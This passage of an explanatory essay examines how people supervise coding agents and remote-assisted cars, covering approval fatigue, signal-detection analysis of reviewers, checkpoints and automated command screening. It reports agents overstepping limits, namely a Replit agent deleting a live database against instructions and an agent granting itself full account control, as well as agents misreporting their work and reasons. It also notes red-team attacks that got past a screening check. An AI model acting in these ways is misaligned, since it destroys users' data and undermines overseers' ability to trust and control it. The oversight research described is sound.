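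Markey's office found that no general federal standards govern remote assistance. NHTSA has set training and reporting requirements for Zoox as part of an exemption for its vehicles, and Zoox also cites a California rule on training remote staff. Otherwise the companies mostly refer to a voluntary industry guide from 2023. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that guide in 2025, including a multi-day visit to one of its centres. Waymo reports that it passed, but does not mention measuring how often agents answer wrongly.

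Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced plans for a bill on where operators work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting. Rules on location and delay would probably not have prevented the Austin incident, which involved an agent in the United States and, as far as anyone knows, a normal connection. A reporting rule could help if it covered wrong answers that cause no crash. NHTSA's new inquiry would also benefit from separating incidents in which the software moved the car by itself from those in which an agent had told it the way was clear.

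## People supervising software agents: approval and interruption

The remote assistant in Austin answered one question about one car. A programmer working with a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and changes software) may have to answer dozens or hundreds of questions a day, usually in the middle of other work. An agent asked to fix a fault in an online shop might search the files, rewrite several, install a software library, run tests and send the result to the project's shared code repository. It does this by issuing commands to the computer, and a wrong one can delete a customer database or publish a password.

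A programmer supervising a coding agent can approve each command before it runs, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work. Many people spend much of their working week doing this. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### What developers do to keep an agent in check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day at work. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, although some kept the default settings. Then they worked out a plan with the agent and divided the task into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned to do this after an agent made a technical decision in one part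 of a project, did not retain it, and made a different decision in another part hours later.

Most of them did not watch the agent while it worked, and noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Interrupting did not always help. One developer found that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

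The developers interviewed mostly described reviewing finished code. This is slow because people read their own code faster than anyone else's. An agent may also change other things when it corrects a fault, so the developer has to read everything again. To save time, the developers had adopted shortcuts. The table pairs each shortcut with a planted error that could test it. These errors are suggestions and do not come from the interviews.

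| Shortcut | When it fails | Planted error that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan | A change that the plan does not mention |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests do not cover the fault | Code that passes every test but mishandles an untested case |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | The fault is small, or the summary is wrong | One harmful line in a long, tidy change |
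| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The developer cannot recognise a fault | Misuse of a library the developer has never used |

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed, which is poor protection if both tend to make the same mistake.

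Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but the interviews did not measure how many errors people miss when they use them. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants also gave their agents small tasks, and ignoring an agent is much less risky for two minutes than for an afternoon.

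### Approving, switching approval off and interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. About 43 percent had a standing rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, and a Python program can do almost anything that a direct command can.

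Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this behaviour to approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them.

People supervise software agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, people did so over 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

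Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is possible, but users who have switched off approvals can no longer refuse a request, so they may be interrupting the agent where they would previously have refused. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

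Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. In 32 percent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Nobody knows how many other turns users should have interrupted.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask what the user wants, which is a handover rather than an intervention by the user. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. These questions are useful when the agent is unsure, but it doesn't ask them when it is confident and wrong.

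### Judging a reviewer by more than approvals

Suppose an agent makes 500 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A reviewer stops 60 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones. She stops 3 harmful requests and about 25 harmless ones, so only about 11 percent of her stops are justified. She lets the other 2 harmful requests through.

Her approval rate is 94.4 percent. A colleague who stopped 28 requests at random, without reading them, would have the same approval rate but catch on average 0.3 of the 5 harmful requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code could therefore come from careful users with a well-behaved agent or from users who approve requests without reading them.

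Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that an approval rate mixes together. Each request strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she stops everything above some threshold. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, if the impressions in each group form bell curves of equal width:

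$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful requests stopped}) - z(\text{share of harmless requests stopped})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer in the example, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. If she becomes more or less cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, *d′* stays the same and her results move along a fixed curve.

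| Harmless requests she stops | Harmful requests she catches, of 5 | Share of her stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 1.7 | 25% |
| 25 (5%) | 3.0 | 11% |
| 99 (20%) | 4.3 | 4% |

Moving from the second row to the third catches 1.3 more harmful requests but adds 74 needless stops, or about 58 for each extra harmful request caught. The added stops are worthwhile if the harmful request would wipe a company's database, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. The same reviewer should therefore use different thresholds for different kinds of request.

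Raising her sensitivity is better than moving her threshold. If a clearer display or better knowledge of the project raised *d′* to 3, she could catch 4.6 of the 5 harmful requests while still stopping 5 percent of the harmless ones. For a command that deletes files, a clearer display might show which files will be deleted and whether a backup exists.

The last column of the table also helps explain approval fatigue. When harm is rare, even a good reviewer's stops are mostly unnecessary, so she has reason to stop less often. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes the same problem among teams that watch company networks for intruders. In a 2023 survey, such teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and reported that 83 percent were false. Analysts reasonably learn to ignore the kinds of alert that are usually harmless,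 but they can then miss a real attack that triggers the same kind of alert.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

To measure directly how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Claude Code's automated check, which screens commands in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

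Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This fits approval fatigue, but part of the drop may also be because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so make up more of the testers who reached the later commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, much like the Volvo drivers whose obstacle was a balloon. A developer might read more carefully when a command would delete her own work. Anthropic also makes the automated check that did so well. It did not report how often the check or the testers stopped harmless commands, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. If the testers refused 3 percent of harmless requests, the same share that Claude Code's users refuse of all requests, their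 *d′* would be about 0.8, less than half that of the invented reviewer.

The testers added little protection beyond the automated check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those (5 percent). They caught 137 of the 937 that the check had blocked (15 percent), so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone.

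That experiment covers a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of pull requests for up to seven months in 2025. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code that somebody has to approve before they take effect. Each reviewer had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, and together they had written 11,429 reviews.

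| | Earliest tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Over the same months, approvals of changes written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes had not become shorter either. Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most tended to be those whose comments fell the most. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, since a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

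The comments are weak evidence for that conclusion, because people mostly comment on code when they find something wrong with it. If the agents' code had improved, attentive reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The median time from a change's submission to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that was probably waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. A project could separate the two explanations by planting faults of equal difficulty in early and late reviews, as researchers do with radiologists, and comparing how many the reviewers catch.

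### Before, during or after

The best moment for a check depends mainly on whether the action can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as a warning. A review the next morning would have come too late to prevent the deletion, and a user who relied on the agent's report might have stopped looking for a backup.

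Actions like this need approval in advance, and they seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see about 4 of the 500 requests in the example and could read each one properly. But software has to identify those four. Sending code to a public store may permanently reveal a secret, for example, even though sending the same code to a private store is routine. Claude produced the 0.8 percent estimate, and it could not see what customers' systems did with its output.

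Checkpoints suit mistakes that can be undone but that later steps build on. If a person checks the work every 20 steps, an average of about ten more steps will be built on a mistake before the next check. Checking every 5 steps would reduce that to about two, but it would require four times as many checks and bring back the fatigue. Checkpoints fit naturally after the agent writes its plan and after it finishes each piece that can be tested separately.

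Review after the fact is enough for work that nobody is using yet. It can also reveal patterns across many tasks, such as an agent that keeps asking for more access than it needs. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, because it uses data from days or weeks of operation to prevent future harm.

When an agent does something unauthorised, the harm depends on how long it takes someone to notice and how long it then takes to contain the damage. Pressing "stop" only prevents the agent's next action. Somebody may still have to cancel a published password, find every file the agent changed and shut down programs it left running. An exercise should therefore measure the time from the unauthorised action until the agent can do no further harm.

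Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes between interventions that pause a system, temporarily take over the detailed work, or change a rule or threshold for the case at hand. He argues that an intervention should end by itself after a set time or event, so that nobody has to remember to return the system to normal. A "don't ask again" button has no such limit, so a user who clicks it to get through one tedious afternoon may remove the check for months.

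### A model of when to take control back

Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice between letting an agent work alone and having a person direct it. It rests on the idea that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result of that edit then misleads it further. A simplified version of their formula for the error rate λ at time *t* is:

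$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

The first term, μ, is the ordinary error rate. Each past error, at time *tᵢ*, adds an amount φ that shrinks as time passes.

In an invented example, an agent normally makes one error an hour. Each error raises the rate by 2 an hour, and this increase halves every 15 minutes. If the agent makes two errors 15 minutes apart, the rate immediately after the second is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 errors an hour. After another half hour without errors, it falls to 1.75.

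Suppose each error costs €50, a person in charge would halve the error rate, and her time costs €60 an hour. At 4 errors an hour, she would save €100 an hour, which is more than her time costs, so she should take over. At 1.75 errors an hour, she would save only about €44, so she should hand control back. The full model also counts the later errors that her checking would prevent and includes a cost for every change of control, which discourages switching back and forth.

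The model makes several assumptions:

- Checking weakens the tendency of one error to lead to others.
- Errors become more frequent after other errors, but their typical severity stays the same.
- The agent does not change while it works.
- The supervisor sees each relevant error, and what kind it is, as soon as it happens.

Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues labelled the errors in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents. They tested their formula on 78 sessions they had set aside, and it predicted errors better than a model that ignored past ones. It also did better on a second dataset, which had 270 failures in about 9,000 decisions. But the 78 sessions contained only 52 errors, the labels were provisional, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. They tested the decision rule only in simulations, where it did better than leaving either the person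 or the agent in charge throughout.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because the testers missed most dangerous commands while looking straight at them, and the interviewed developers seldom watched their agents. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in noticing errors would let them accumulate, and that steady supervision might then be worth more than their model suggests. The model still supports a useful rule of thumb that after two errors in quick succession, a user should closely check the agent's assumptions about the project before letting it continue.

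### Fewer and weightier approvals

The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its permission requests, which suggests that they think about the larger decisions. However, people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent does not measure how often users catch problems. A fair test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for half the users and in a series of permission requests for the other half.

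Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of reviews to how busy the operator is. Their example is a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network alongside other duties. When the submarine is in a crowded passage, software would hold back minor alerts and show only the riskiest step of a serious one. It would keep a record of everything it had handled alone and sometimes make the sailor review a sample. A software company could do something similar for an engineer handling an outage. Nobody has tested this design yet, and Conklin and colleagues warn that it could itself encourage rubber-stamping.

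### Giving a reason before approving

Requiring developers to write why a command is safe may make them less likely to approve it by reflex. The closest evidence comes from other fields, where people seem to judge more independently when asked for their own judgement before they see a machine's answer. But a developer could still paste "needed for the build" fifty times a day, with as little thought as Bainbridge's operators gave to copying down readings. Requiring a written reason is more plausible for four irreversible actions than for 500 commands.

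The agent could give the reason instead, which is easier for the user but less reliable. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents misstate why they did something perhaps 10 percent of the time, and sound just as confident when they are wrong. A reason that the user can check, such as "the folder contains only temporary files", is more useful than an assurance that the command is safe.

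### Automated screening

Screening has the most evidence, though most of that evidence comes from a company that sells it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic screening the default on several of its plans. It blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case at the company, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to give itself full control of the account. A person shown only a long technical command might well have approved it.

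Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Where users approved commands by hand, 6.3 percent of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent where commands were checked automatically. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the harm ratings came from a language model. Separately, the outside firm Apollo Research attacked the automatic check with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

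One customer found at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions, but again nobody has reported how many of the blocks were needless. If the check stops too much harmless work, users will switch it off as they did the permission requests.

The check also creates a new handover to the user. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may not have followed the work for an hour, and she has to judge requests from a session in which actions have repeatedly looked dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they review a few changes carefully, because the testers did so badly with a stream of requests.

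Some safeguards do not depend on a supervisor's alertness or judgement at the time, just as some cars can stop safely by themselves. For example, an agent can be denied access to the live database. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by confining it to a sealed-off part of the computer, though each new thing the agent has to reach requires extra configuration. Users can also write rules that forbid certain actions, and Anthropic's documentation specifies that these apply even when permission requests are off.

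### Practice without AI

As automated checks improve, people get less practice at finding errors themselves. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use signal detection to model the possible effects. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 percent for one with a poorer checker. The first organisation sees no reason to pay for practice, and when its checker fails, its staff detect only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent for the second organisation's staff.

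These figures come from a model, not measurements. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods once the first organisation starts training again, but the figures show why training after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. The organisation's staff can catch more errors at once by being more cautious. If they accept false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of errors. That would be tolerable for a day or two, but they would soon have too many needless checks to do.

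There is no comparable experiment with developers. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. This was a correlation, so it does not prove that extra practice would have helped the weaker pilots. Regulators still require a minimum amount of recent practice. An American airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and a reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter.

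A software company could adopt a similar rule, for example by having each developer review one change a week without an agent's summary or an automated check. Gan and Gan would go further and set the minimum amount of practice by results. The company would decide what share of a particular kind of error its staff must be able to catch unaided, test them on planted examples, and adjust the amount of practice until they catch that share.
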